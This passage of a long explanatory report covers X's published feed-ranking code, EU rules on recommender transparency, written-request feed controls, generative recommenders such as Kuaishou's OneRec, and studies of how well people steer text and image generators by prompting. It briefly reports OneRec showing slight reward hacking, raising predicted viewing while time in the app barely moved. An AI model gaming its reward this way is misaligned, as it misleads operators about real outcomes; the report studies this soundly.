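Readers of the code also have to trust that it matches what runs on X's servers. Several commenters on Slashdot doubted this, and publishing the code can't prove it. Business Standard reported that outside specialists reviewed the August code before its release, but a code review doesn't show that the code matches the live system. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk had promised on 15 July that X would release its entire codebase after a security review, and that a comparison with the live system would follow. Outsiders can check a few rules, for instance by muting a word and looking for posts that contain it, but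 they have no comparable test for a scoring weight, because they see its effect only in combination with the model's hidden predictions.

The code also goes out of date. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Musk's promise in January to publish new code every four weeks with notes on the changes. X's documentation describes an update on 15 May, about 16 weeks after the 20 January release. If X changed a setting between August and October, an explanation of an October post based on the August numbers could be wrong.

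### What European law requires X to explain

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language. Parameters here are the criteria for choosing content, not the numbers a model learns in training. Platforms must explain why they suggest certain information to a user, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

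Article 27 also requires platforms to describe any options users have to change or influence the main criteria. If a platform offers several ways to order content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface where the ranked content appears. The article doesn't require platforms to create such options, but Article 38 requires the largest platforms, including X, to offer at least one recommender option that doesn't rely on profiling. Neither article gives users the right to set their own ranking weight for replies or to have the feed show them half as many gambling posts.

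X's August code contains some of what Article 27 requires. The scoring weights indicate relative importance, and the comment about rare and common actions gives a reason for it. But Article 27 calls for plain language in the terms and conditions, and this explanation is in a code repository that most users will never open. A platform could also write a clear paragraph about predicted likes and replies without publishing any code.

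The article is about the system's main criteria and doesn't require an explanation for each post. This mattered less when engineers chose the features, because a platform could name a criterion such as "how often you have liked this author" and a user could compare it with their own behaviour. For the 2026 ranker, the equivalent criterion is the viewer's engagement history. That is accurate, but it applies equally to every post in the feed, so users can't tell from it which of their 128 engagements led to the betting post.

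## Recommenders that take written requests or generate their items

The ranking model in X's 2026 feed gets its information about a viewer mainly from past engagements, which the viewer can't correct the way they would correct a sentence. Some recommenders now give users a new means of control by using a language model to rank items by a description in ordinary words, such as "more documentaries, nothing about crime". Others generate the identifier of the next item piece by piece, as a language model generates text, which can remove the scores that operators previously adjusted.

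### Ranking films by a written profile

A *written profile* is a short text about a person's tastes. A language model can draft it from the person's history, and the person can then edit it. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, tested whether film recommendations follow such edits. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, read the titles, descriptions and ratings of 50 films from a MovieLens user's history and write a paragraph about the user's taste. They then ranked films in two ways:

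- The language model reads the profile with one film's title and description and predicts a score, then does the same for every other film.
- A second model turns the profile and each film's text into embeddings and ranks films by how similar their embeddings are to the profile's.

The usual edit added one sentence, such as one saying that the user does not want to see mystery films. The researchers tried this with 19 genres and 75 content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where visitors vote on whether a film contains things like cannibalism or the death of a dog. They used ten users for each of the 94 labels. For each user, the system ranked the same 100 films, half of which had the label, before and after the edit.

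They measured the response with the AUC, which is the share of all pairs of one labelled and one unlabelled film in which the labelled film ranked higher. Suppose a list runs crime film, comedy, crime film, western. A crime film ranks above another film in three of the four pairs, so the AUC for crime is 0.75. If the list changes to comedy, crime film, western, crime film, the AUC falls to 0.25.

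| Ranking method | Change when asked for more | Change when asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scores | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Embedding similarity | +0.064 | +0.047 |
| Language-model scores, with the label added to each film's text | +0.130 | −0.168 |

With 50 films of each kind there are 2,500 pairs, so a change of −0.027 means only about 67 pairs switched in the direction the user wanted. The embedding method moved unwanted films up. The researchers suspect that any mention of a subject, even "does not want to see mystery films", makes the profile's embedding more like those of films on that subject. The embedding method is the faster of the two, but it may recommend more crime films to a user who types "nothing about crime".

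### Which requests worked

Requests about genres had more than three times as strong an effect as requests about content warnings. Asking for fewer documentaries changed the AUC by −0.178, but asking for fewer romances changed it by only −0.006. War was the easiest genre to increase and one of the hardest to decrease. Asking to avoid films in which a dog dies changed the AUC by only −0.001.

The averages also leave out 53 other content warnings because the language model often refused to write about them or misread them. It refused most often when a user asked for more of a sensitive subject, such as prejudice or graphic imagery.

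The last row of the table is close to a test of a tag-based recommender, which Zhou and colleagues didn't include. When each film's text stated whether the label applied, requests for less worked about six times as well. Much of the difficulty was therefore that the model lacked information about which films contained the unwanted material. The tag genome limits requests to 1,128 tags, but it already has a score for every tag on each film. Written requests can mention anything, but they seem to work best when the items have labels for the same thing.

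Even with the labels, the language model only partly followed the request. A filter using the same labels would rank every unwanted film last, bringing the AUC to 0. From a starting AUC of 0.5, that is a change of −0.5, three times the model's change.

Wording had only a small effect on the size of the response. Requests for "only" films of a certain kind raised the AUC by 0.057, and requests for "more" raised it by 0.047. A list that fully followed a request for only mysteries, ranking them above all other films, would have an AUC of 1. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a more direct control over strength. Users would see a log of their past instructions, with "up" and "down" controls beside each one to correct a change that was too small or too large.

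To look for side effects, the researchers tracked the film each user had actually watched next. They ranked it only against films of the same kind, labelled or unlabelled, because the edit should move all of those together. Its average position among those 50 films dropped by 3.4 places in the worst case and changed by less than one place in the others. These small average changes suggest that the edit preserved the rest of the user's taste, but they could hide larger moves in opposite directions.

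### Written requests on Instagram, Threads and YouTube

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users a list of topics that it has inferred from their activity. They can remove topics or type in what they want more or less of (PhoneArena, *Instagram is giving you the reins for its algorithm*, 2025). Instagram began testing it on short videos in October 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026 (Social Media Today, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). But users can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, 2026). Net Influencer reported that users asked for more of these posts in the most-liked comments on a post by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri.

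On Threads, another Meta app, a user can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. Kumari (2026), in *Threads introduces 'Dear Algo' AI feature to personalise feed*, reports that the request changes the user's feed for three days and that other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. This suits someone who wants to follow a tournament for a weekend. It is less suitable for someone trying to give up gambling, because they would have to make the request publicly and repeat it every three days.

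YouTube builds a separate feed from a written prompt. Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* (2026) reported the American launch in May. By the autumn, according to Engadget's *Want more control over your YouTube homepage?*, users could save three such feeds, or eight with a paid subscription, and a feed expired after 30 days without use. The ordinary home feed stays in place, so creating a custom feed without betting videos doesn't remove them from the home page. But videos watched in a custom feed count towards the viewer's history, according to The News International's *YouTube custom feeds could finally fix your homepage*, so a person who makes a poker feed for one evening may see more poker on the home page afterwards.

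These descriptions cover what people can ask for but don't measure how closely the feeds match those requests. The independent audits of YouTube and TikTok described earlier tested buttons and viewing behaviour, not written requests. In the TikTok audit, researchers gave several accounts the same history. Future audits could do the same, then submit a written request from one account but not another.

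People may also leave important cases out of their requests. Someone who asks for "nothing about crime" might still want a documentary about a wrongful conviction, and a system can't tell this from the request alone. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, observe that users who define a feed in words often fail to foresee its gaps and edge cases, and propose an interview to help users find them.

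### Writing a video's identifier

A generative model writes its output as a sequence of units called *tokens*, which in a language model are words or parts of words. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has billions of videos, too many to give each its own token, so its OneRec system gives each video a *semantic identifier*, a sequence of three tokens that goes from broad to specific.

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), by Kuaishou's engineers, explains how they build one. They first compute an embedding from the video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text and images, and train it so that videos with similar audiences have similar embeddings. They then find the nearest of a set of cluster centres, subtract that centre and repeat the process on what is left. With an embedding of only one number, 7.3, and three invented centres at each step, it would work like this:

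| Step | Number to match | Available centres | Nearest centre | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 0, 5, 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | −2, 0, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |

The identifier is (2, 3, 3). Similar videos often share their first token or two, so the model can apply what it learned from old videos to a new one that nobody has watched. A computer forms the clusters by grouping the data, though, and they have no names. An engineer could look at the videos under token 2 and decide they are mostly about card games, but nobody defined the token that way.

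To recommend a video, OneRec reads the person's history and writes the three tokens in order. The probability of an identifier is

P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two)

If these are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the identifier has a probability of 0.01. The system keeps the most probable partial identifiers at each step and finishes with up to 512 candidates.

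*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes how OneRec replaces separate stages for retrieval, rough ranking and fine ranking with one model. In X's feed, an operator can change the scoring weight of a reply because the ranker predicts replies separately. OneRec's 0.01 is a kind of score, but it has no separate part for replies that an operator could multiply by 5, because the balance between likes, replies and viewing time is now in the model's parameters.

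The design is attractive for other reasons. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version increased viewing time on Kuaishou by 1.6%, and the later report puts its running costs at 10.6% of the old system's. According to *ReAlign* (2026), companies have since applied similar designs to shopping search and advertising.

### Kuaishou's reward models

Kuaishou's engineers reintroduce their preferences through a *reward model*, a separate learned model that scores the videos OneRec generates. It predicts several user actions and combines the predictions into one number, the P-Score. Because the model learns how to combine them, it can weight a comment differently for different users, which a fixed scoring weight can't do.

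People still choose weights, but they apply them while training the reward model, to set how much an error in predicting each action counts. Changing a weight affects the P-Score only after the reward model has trained further, and OneRec only after it has trained on the new scores. An engineer therefore can't calculate in advance how the change will reorder two videos, which was possible with X's reply weight.

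OneRec learns by comparing the rewards of candidates for the same user. Suppose it generates three videos with rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. Their average is 0.4, so training makes the third more likely and the other two less likely. If the third is a clip from a "viral content farm", an account that mass-produces recycled videos, the engineers can multiply its reward by a number below 1. With a multiplier of 0.4, its reward becomes 0.28 and the average 0.26, so training now favours the second video most.

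OneRec showed far more of these clips when no filter followed it. The engineers reduced the reward whenever the clips exceeded a chosen share, and their exposure fell by 9.59% while viewing time and time in the app stayed stable. The report calls this precise control that traditional systems can't offer. That seems too strong, since X's feed uses an ordinary rule to multiply the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. The report doesn't say which videos replaced the clips.

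Training OneRec on rewards also caused more than half of the identifiers it generated to be invalid, meaning that they matched no real video. With 8,192 possible tokens at each step, there are about 550 billion possible identifiers, and most are invalid. When training lowered the probability of videos that scored poorly, it concentrated probability on a few identifiers and left many valid ones about as unlikely as invalid ones. The engineers then added a reward for valid identifiers. When they applied it only to the five most probable candidates, those five became valid but the rest eventually got worse. Applying it to five random candidates instead raised the overall share of valid identifiers to 95%.

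The model also showed slight *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without achieving what the reward stands for. One version of the training raised the predicted chance of viewing by 5.61% over another version, but raised time in the app by only 0.04%. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) treats reward hacking as a risk of relying only on reward models, and presents a successor that aligns more closely with feedback from real users.

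The strongest results came from a version that restored a scoring step. The reward model scored OneRec's finished candidates and selected among them before users saw any. In a one-week test on Kuaishou's main app, the two versions compared with the old system as follows:

| Measure | OneRec alone | With reward-model selection |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% |
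| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% |

According to the company's own figures, a single generative model could match the old system on time in the app, but with fewer likes, follows and comments. The version that improved all four measures kept a separate score, which an operator could again act on directly.

### Pinterest's budgets

Pinterest, a site where people save images and links called pins, lets its operators choose which user action the model should aim for. In *PinRec*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a model on users' histories, and for each example the model is also given the action the person took on the next pin, such as saving or clicking. If an operator later chooses saving, the model generates an embedding of a pin that the person is likely to save, and the system retrieves the real pins with the nearest embeddings. The engineers had tried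 semantic identifiers, but too many pins ended up with the same identifier.

The operator sets a budget for each action. To retrieve 1,000 pins with a budget of 0.6 for saves and 0.2 for clicks, the system finds 600 pins near the "save" embedding, 200 near the "click" embedding and 200 for other actions. Changing the split requires no retraining.

In a live test, Agarwal and colleagues split the budget between saves and clicks differently for each of five groups of users. When more of the budget went to saves, people saved more of the model's pins and clicked on fewer. The engineers could predict the direction of the effect but had to run the test to find its size. The budget applies to actions such as saves and clicks, so, like X's scoring weights, it does little for someone who wants fewer gambling pins.

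PinRec only supplies candidates, and Pinterest's usual ranking models still select from them, so the existing controls remain. A later Pinterest project, *UniPinRec* (2026), aims to unify retrieval and ranking.

### Constraints while the model writes

An operator can also restrict which tokens the model may generate. The program stores all permitted identifiers as a tree and, at each step, blocks any token that doesn't lead to one of them. This rules out empty identifiers, whereas Kuaishou's reward for valid identifiers still left about 5% of them empty. Removing every video with a gambling label from the tree would prevent the model from generating one, provided the labels are right and no other video shares the identifier. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) concerns a related approach, in which a reward guides the model as it generates tokens.

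A constraint can still have side effects. Suppose poker and bridge videos share a first token, and the model gives poker a probability of 50%, bridge 10% and cooking 40%. If the operator removes poker and rescales the rest, bridge should get 20% (10 of the remaining 50) and cooking 80%.

But a model that picks one token at a time still chooses the shared first token 60% of the time. Bridge is then the only option left, so its share rises from 10% to 60%. A system that compares complete identifiers by their original probabilities avoids this.

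### Whether a profile explains a recommendation

Suppose a recommender shows someone a documentary about chess and cites a line in their written profile, "enjoys documentaries about games". This explanation may be wrong if the ranking doesn't depend on that line. The profile may also misdescribe the person's history, since a language model wrote it and the SteerEval prompt told the model to be definitive and not to hedge.

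In SteerEval, the ranker received only the user's profile and the films' texts, not the user's clicks. The profile was therefore its only information about the user, but that doesn't show which sentence in the profile affected a film's rank. One can test the line about games by deleting it and ranking the films again. If the chess documentary stays in the same place, the line wasn't the reason for its position.

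SteerEval's edits are a version of this test, and the result depended on the subject of the request. Asking for fewer documentaries did lower their ranking, so a recommender could fairly cite that request as a reason they became rarer. Asking to avoid films in which a dog dies changed almost nothing, so citing that request would usually be false. For 18 of the 94 labels, asking for less did not, on average, lower the ranking of films with that label.

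Commercial feeds are harder to check because they may use clicks as well. YouTube's custom feeds work only if the viewer keeps search and watch history switched on, according to Gupta, in *How to use YouTube's new AI update to take total control*. Instagram drafts its topic list from people's activity, so the list could describe a feed accurately even if the clicks behind it did most of the work. To separate the two influences, a researcher could give accounts conflicting information:

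| | History of betting videos | History of cooking videos |
|---|---|---|
| Profile asks for betting | Both point to betting | Betting if the profile decides |
| Profile asks for cooking | Cooking if the profile decides | Both point to cooking |

The two accounts with conflicting information would show whether the profile or the history had more influence. SteerEval can't show this, because its ranker had no click history.

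OneRec takes as input the person's age and gender, their 20 most recent videos and a compressed record of up to 100,000 earlier ones, so there is no written profile for an explanation to cite. The tokens it generates identify a video but don't explain why it was chosen. An engineer could look for a counterfactual explanation by removing some past views and generating the recommendations again, but would have far more combinations to try than with the 128 engagements in X's feed.

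## Experiments on steering text and image generators with prompts

The written requests in SteerEval could only reorder existing films. A text or image generator makes something new, so a person can ask for things that no catalogue contains. But if the result is wrong, the person can't easily tell whether the model can't make what they want or a different prompt would have worked. Three studies measured how close people can get to a particular output by prompting.

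### What a model can make and what a user can get

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, divide a user's shortfall into two parts. Imagine scoring every possible image by how well it serves the user's purpose. Let B be the score of the best possible image, M the score of the best image the model can make, and U the score of the image the user ends up with. Then

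B − U = (B − M) + (M − U)

The *producibility gap*, B − M, comes from the limits of the model. The *steerability gap*, M − U, comes from the user's failure to get the best image the model could have made. If B, M and U are 10, 9 and 5, the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. A better model that closed the first gap but left the second unchanged would raise the user's score only from 5 to 6.

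Common tests of image generators rate the quality of their images, so they give little information about the second gap. Measuring steerability alone would also be misleading, because a model that could make only one image would have no steerability gap. Every prompt would produce the best image the model could make, but almost nobody could use it.

Vafa and colleagues tested a milder version of this restriction with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Image generators start from a random number called a *seed*, so one prompt can produce many images. When they limited the model to fewer seeds, people came closer to the images they were aiming for, but the model became less able to match images made by other models.

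### Reproducing an image from the same model

To isolate the steerability gap, Vafa and colleagues had a model generate an image, showed it to a participant and asked the participant to reproduce it by prompting the same model. The producibility gap was zero because the model had already generated the target image. Participants had five attempts and could revise their prompt after seeing each result. Other people then rated how closely the attempts matched the target.

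The experiment had 277 participants, 554 goal images and ten models: four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, DALL-E 2 and 3, two Flux models, Ideogram v2 Turbo and Photon Flash. Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They would have been "very unsatisfied" with 27% and "very satisfied" with 10%.

Further attempts didn't help much. In 62% of cases, the fifth image was closer to the goal than the first, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash.

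Poor descriptions can't fully explain these results. Raters also compared each participant's first prompt with the goal image and the image the model made from that prompt, and in 54% of cases they thought the prompt described the goal better. For the fifth prompt this rose to 62%, perhaps because people's descriptions of the goal improved faster than the images did.

Not knowing the seed doesn't seem to explain the results either. Participants didn't know which seed had produced the goal image, so even the original prompt might have given them a different picture. In another survey, participants could choose seeds as well as prompts on the eight models that allow it, but the results didn't change significantly.

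People did better when judged by their best attempt instead of their last. On DreamSim, a learned measure of how similar two images look, the best attempt scored 23% higher than the first on average. But the best of several attempts will usually beat the first even if nobody learns anything. To estimate this effect, the researchers took the first prompts of 100 participants and had the language model GPT-4o rewrite them without seeing the goal or any results.

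GPT-4o achieved 52% of the participants' improvement when given as many rewrites as they had, and 87% when given 20. Much of what looked like learning may therefore have come from trying again. But the rewrites weren't entirely random, because the researchers asked GPT-4o for "more detailed" versions, and extra detail may help whatever the goal is.

A smaller study found similar problems with text. Participants saw a news headline and a language model's rewrite of it in a particular style, and tried to get the same model to produce that rewrite. The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash. Raters were very satisfied with only about 17% of the results. The last headline participants generated was closer to the rewrite than their first 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. Participants couldn't use words from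 the rewrite in their prompts, which made the task harder than ordinary use.

Both tasks are also stricter than most real requests. Someone who wants a lighthouse for a birthday card might be happy with hundreds of different pictures. The results matter more to someone who already has a picture in mind, or who likes the lighthouse and wants only the lamp changed.

### Choosing from suggested images

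Vafa and colleagues also tried a method that requires less writing. The participant enters one prompt, and the system shows two variations of the resulting image. It makes them by slightly changing the random numbers and the prompt embedding from which the model generates the image. The participant chooses a variation or keeps the current image, and the system suggests two more.

Large variations are useful when the current image is far from the goal, and small ones when it is close. The researchers trained a program to set the size of the variations. They used reinforcement learning, which makes choices that earn higher rewards more likely. In training, simulated users always chose the image closest to their goal, and the program earned a higher reward the closer the final image was to that goal. The program wasn't given the goal and set the size based on the round and whether the user had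 accepted the previous suggestion.

In a study with 500 participants, the researchers compared the methods on general images and on geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words. The table shows the average gain in DreamSim similarity to the goal from the first image to the last, and how often the last image was closer to the goal than the first.

| Method | General images: gain | Last image closer | Tile patterns: gain | Last image closer |
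|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Suggested images, untrained | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Suggested images, trained | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

The trained method's average gain was more than twice that from rewriting prompts. DreamSim may overstate this gain, because the researchers used it for both the training reward and the final comparison. The untrained version also did better than rewriting, without that advantage. All these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a much older model than most of those in the main experiment.

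*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a system that asks people visual questions and builds a list of requirements from their answers. Its 64 participants edited that list directly in only 13% of their actions and spent most of their effort answering the questions. People seem willing to choose instead of write, although these counts don't measure how closely the final images matched what participants wanted.

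### Measuring a change in several attributes

A similarity score can show that an output missed its goal, but not how it missed. Chang and colleagues used formulas to measure four attributes of a text: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They scaled each from 0 to 1, so every text has a position in a four-dimensional space. A request to rewrite a text then involves the positions of the original, the target and the result.

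- *Steering error* is the straight-line distance between the target and the result.
- *Miscalibration* is how far the result overshoots or falls short in the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change.
- *Orthogonality* is how far the text moved at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the total distance it moved.

All three are zero for a perfect rewrite. In an example with two attributes, the original text has a reading difficulty of 0.2 and a formality of 0.3. The user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 and the same formality, and the model returns a text with 0.6 for both.

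steering error = √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32

miscalibration = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

orthogonality = 0.3 / √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.6

The next table adds two other possible rewrites.

| Rewrite | Difficulty | Formality | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Too small a change | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Right change, with a side effect | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.51 |

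The last two have the same steering error but need different fixes. The user could ask for a bigger change in the first, but would have to find a way to undo the extra formality in the second.

Chang and colleagues use orthogonality to measure side effects, but it also rises when a model changes the requested attributes in the wrong proportion. If a user asks for difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to fall by 0.3, a rewrite that raises difficulty by 0.5 and leaves formality unchanged has an orthogonality of 0.6, even though it changed nothing the user wanted to keep. Most requests in the main test concerned three of the four attributes, so a high score there doesn't necessarily mean the fourth changed.

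### Larger models and entangled attributes

The main test paired each of 64 texts with 32 requests. The texts came from news articles, novels, social media and television summaries. Chang and colleagues spread the requests evenly across the possible changes, so that a rare request such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as a common one such as "more formal and longer". They tested 16 models from four families: OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, Llama 3 to 3.3, two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.

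Larger models came closer to making changes of the requested size. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects, measured by orthogonality, hardly improved, and the lowest median for any model was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B. That model's median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing each attribute's level at random.

When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B usually made it more formal too. Its steering error was 0.404 when asked to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions.

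Violence and action can be just as hard to separate in a film catalogue. But a catalogue is fixed, whereas a language model could write a formal text in short, simple sentences. A preliminary analysis by Chang and colleagues suggests that some of the connection between attributes comes from the model rather than from the original texts or the requests.

### What prompting, repeated sampling and training repaired

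The researchers tried three remedies on Llama 3.1 8B. More detailed prompts mainly improved the size of the change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when they added specific editing instructions and removed the instruction to change nothing else. The removed instruction may have made the model too cautious about the changes the user wanted. Orthogonality stayed high with every kind of prompt.

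*Best-of-N sampling* generates N outputs and keeps the best, here the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, the small Llama model reached a median error of 0.404, better than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. Its orthogonality of 0.673 was also better than any model's with one attempt. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but it seldom did.

The error fell slowly with more attempts. Each doubling of N, the number of attempts, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a way to pick the best output. The researchers used formulas, but a person judging by eye might have to read 128 versions of the same text.

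The third remedy used reinforcement learning to change the model's parameters, with a higher reward for a lower steering error. The experiment covered only reading difficulty and formality, and each training request changed only one of them. The table gives average results on new texts.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
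| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training improved the size of the change more than 128 attempts did, but it didn't reduce average side effects. Orthogonality before training looks better than it should because the model copied the original text in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects but ignores the request. The model stopped copying after training.

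When the researchers rewarded only low orthogonality, orthogonality fell to 0.025 but miscalibration rose to 1.463. When they rewarded only low miscalibration, orthogonality rose to 0.366.

Training also nearly removed the difference in side effects between requests that moved the two attributes together and requests that moved them apart. Most of this change came from the easier requests getting worse rather than from better independent control. Their orthogonality score, where higher means more side effects, rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while that of the harder requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. Some of the rise may again have occurred because copying stopped.

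In one rewrite, the trained model was asked to make a news story less formal without changing its reading difficulty, but it raised the measured difficulty as a side effect. It replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted" and added filler that lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33. Because the difficulty formula uses words per sentence and syllables per word, the longer sentences raised the score from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6.

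A person might find the slangier version easier to read, so some of the measured side effects may come from the readability formulas. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B judge which of two texts was harder to read, its choice matched the formula's 73% of the time.

### Reachable and controllable sets

Best-of-N sampling can prove that a good output is possible by finding one, but if it fails, a good output might still exist. Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Apple, worked out how many attempts researchers need before they can conclude that an output is rare or impossible.

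*GenCtrl* treats a dialogue as a control system. The dialogue starts from a given text, the user's prompts are the controls, and a formula or another model measures some attribute of each reply, such as its length. The *reachable set* contains every value of the attribute that some series of prompts can produce from a given starting text. The *controllable set* contains the values that are reachable from every starting text, or in the experiments from at least 90% of them. If prompts can get a model to write sentences of 2 to 8 words after "Hi" and of 3 to 10 words after "Hello", the controllable set for those two starting texts is 3 to 8 words. The definitions also cover other controls, such as activation steering, but the experiments used prompts.

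To estimate a reachable set, the researchers divide the attribute's range into N bins, run dialogues with randomly chosen prompts and record which bins the replies fall into. If a bin has a probability of at least p on each attempt, the chance of missing it m times in a row is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one of N such bins is at most N times that. To keep this chance below a chosen limit δ, they need

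m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and at least as many dialogues as bins. With 10 bins and both δ and p set to 0.05, this gives

log(0.005) / log(0.95) ≈ 103.3

so 104 dialogues are enough. Dividing the range into 100 bins raises the number only to 149. But looking for outputs with a probability of 1% instead of 5% raises it from 104 to 528, so rare outputs cost much more to find than fine distinctions.

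If a bin is empty after 104 dialogues, the researchers can be 95% confident that their prompts reach it less than 5% of the time. This bound is weaker than the geometric result for matrix factorisation, which can rule out every possible rating, because a prompt unlike any in the sample might still reach the empty bin. But the bound requires no knowledge of how the model works, so outsiders can apply it to a commercial model whose parameters they can't see.

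Finding the controllable set means repeating this for many starting texts, which raises the overall risk of error. With 50 starting texts and a 5% risk for each, the chance that all the estimates are complete could be as low as 8%. Reducing the risk for each to 0.1% raises that chance to 95%, but requires 180 dialogues per starting text, or 9,000 in total.

### Which tasks proved controllable

Cheng and colleagues tested the small language models SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. The table shows how much of the requested range was controllable when the first prompt included five examples and the user could give feedback over five turns.

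| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Not all | 100% | 100% |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Even or odd number | Not all | 100% | Not all |

Success at one task did not reliably predict success at another. Qwen3-4B reached every level of formality but only 7% of the range of word lengths. When prompted for long words, it tended to produce stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

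A model can also be accurate on average without being controllable. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it failed with too many starting texts to count as controllable.

The researchers asked image generators for a certain percentage of colour saturation. Two of them, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced images across the whole range, but the correlation between the saturation requested and the saturation produced was below 0.1. Both models met the formal definition of controllability, but someone who asked for a dull picture was about as likely to get a vivid one as a dull one.

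FLUX-s was better at counting. For requests of between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind, the correlation between the requested and generated counts was above 0.9 for a typical kind of object, but the generated count was still off by about 3.5. The image models were worse at placing an object in a named corner and tended to put it in the centre.

Feedback worked in some dialogues but not in others. When asked for a text that was 25.65% formal, Qwen3-4B first wrote one that scored 12.27%. After the user reported that score, it wrote one that scored 25.24%. When the target was 96.31%, its first attempt scored 99.72%. When told that this was too formal, it wrote a polite instruction to proceed to a "designated location", which scored 99.64%. It then changed only the last words, from "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and back to "at once", which barely changed the score.

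Five examples in a single prompt helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than five turns of feedback without examples, while SmolLM3-3B benefited more from the feedback. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones could reach more levels of formality. But without examples, even the largest missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. With examples and feedback, the much smaller Qwen3-4B typically missed by 0.09.

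### Requests nobody programmed, and newer models

These experiments measure how precisely generators follow a request, which rules and tags do best. The advantage of prompts is that people can use them to request attributes that nobody programmed. No engineer built a formality control into Qwen3-4B, yet people could get it to write at every level of formality with five examples and some feedback.

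Operators can also combine the two approaches when they have a formula for what the user wants. For example, a program can measure each draft's length or reading difficulty and prompt the model to try again, much like best-of-N sampling. This works less well for requests that nobody has a formula for, such as "make it sound more like my grandmother".

Experienced users may do better than the participants in these studies, who had five attempts. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, discusses records of people using the image generator Midjourney. Over repeated attempts, users spelled out more of what they wanted instead of relying on the model to infer it. They also picked up "magic words" such as "4k" and "artstation", which improve the images regardless of their ordinary meaning. The paper predicts that people with very specific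 requirements will increasingly edit the image directly and use words only for the parts they are happy to leave open.

Better models should narrow some of the gaps, since larger models generally came closer to the requested amount in the experiments by Chang and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues. The evidence that newer models have fewer side effects is weaker, because orthogonality hardly changed between the older and newer models that Chang and colleagues tested. None of the models in the three studies dates from 2026, so their error rates may not match those of current systems.

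Research from 2026 suggests that precise control is still a problem. *CLPIPS* (2026) describes reproducing a specific image through prompts as a continuing challenge, and develops a measure of image similarity using data from people who tried to match a target image. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for finding the limits of control in different domains and at different levels of detail. Researchers could repeat the reproduction test on any new image generator, since it requires only the model's prompt box, some goal images and people to rate the results.

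## Grok, GPT-4o and narrow fine-tuning: small changes with wide effects

When an operator changes a chatbot's instructions or retrains its model, the change can reach every user before anyone notices a side effect. In 2025 this happened to xAI with its chatbot Grok and to OpenAI with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Researchers have also deliberately produced wide side effects by training models on one narrow task.

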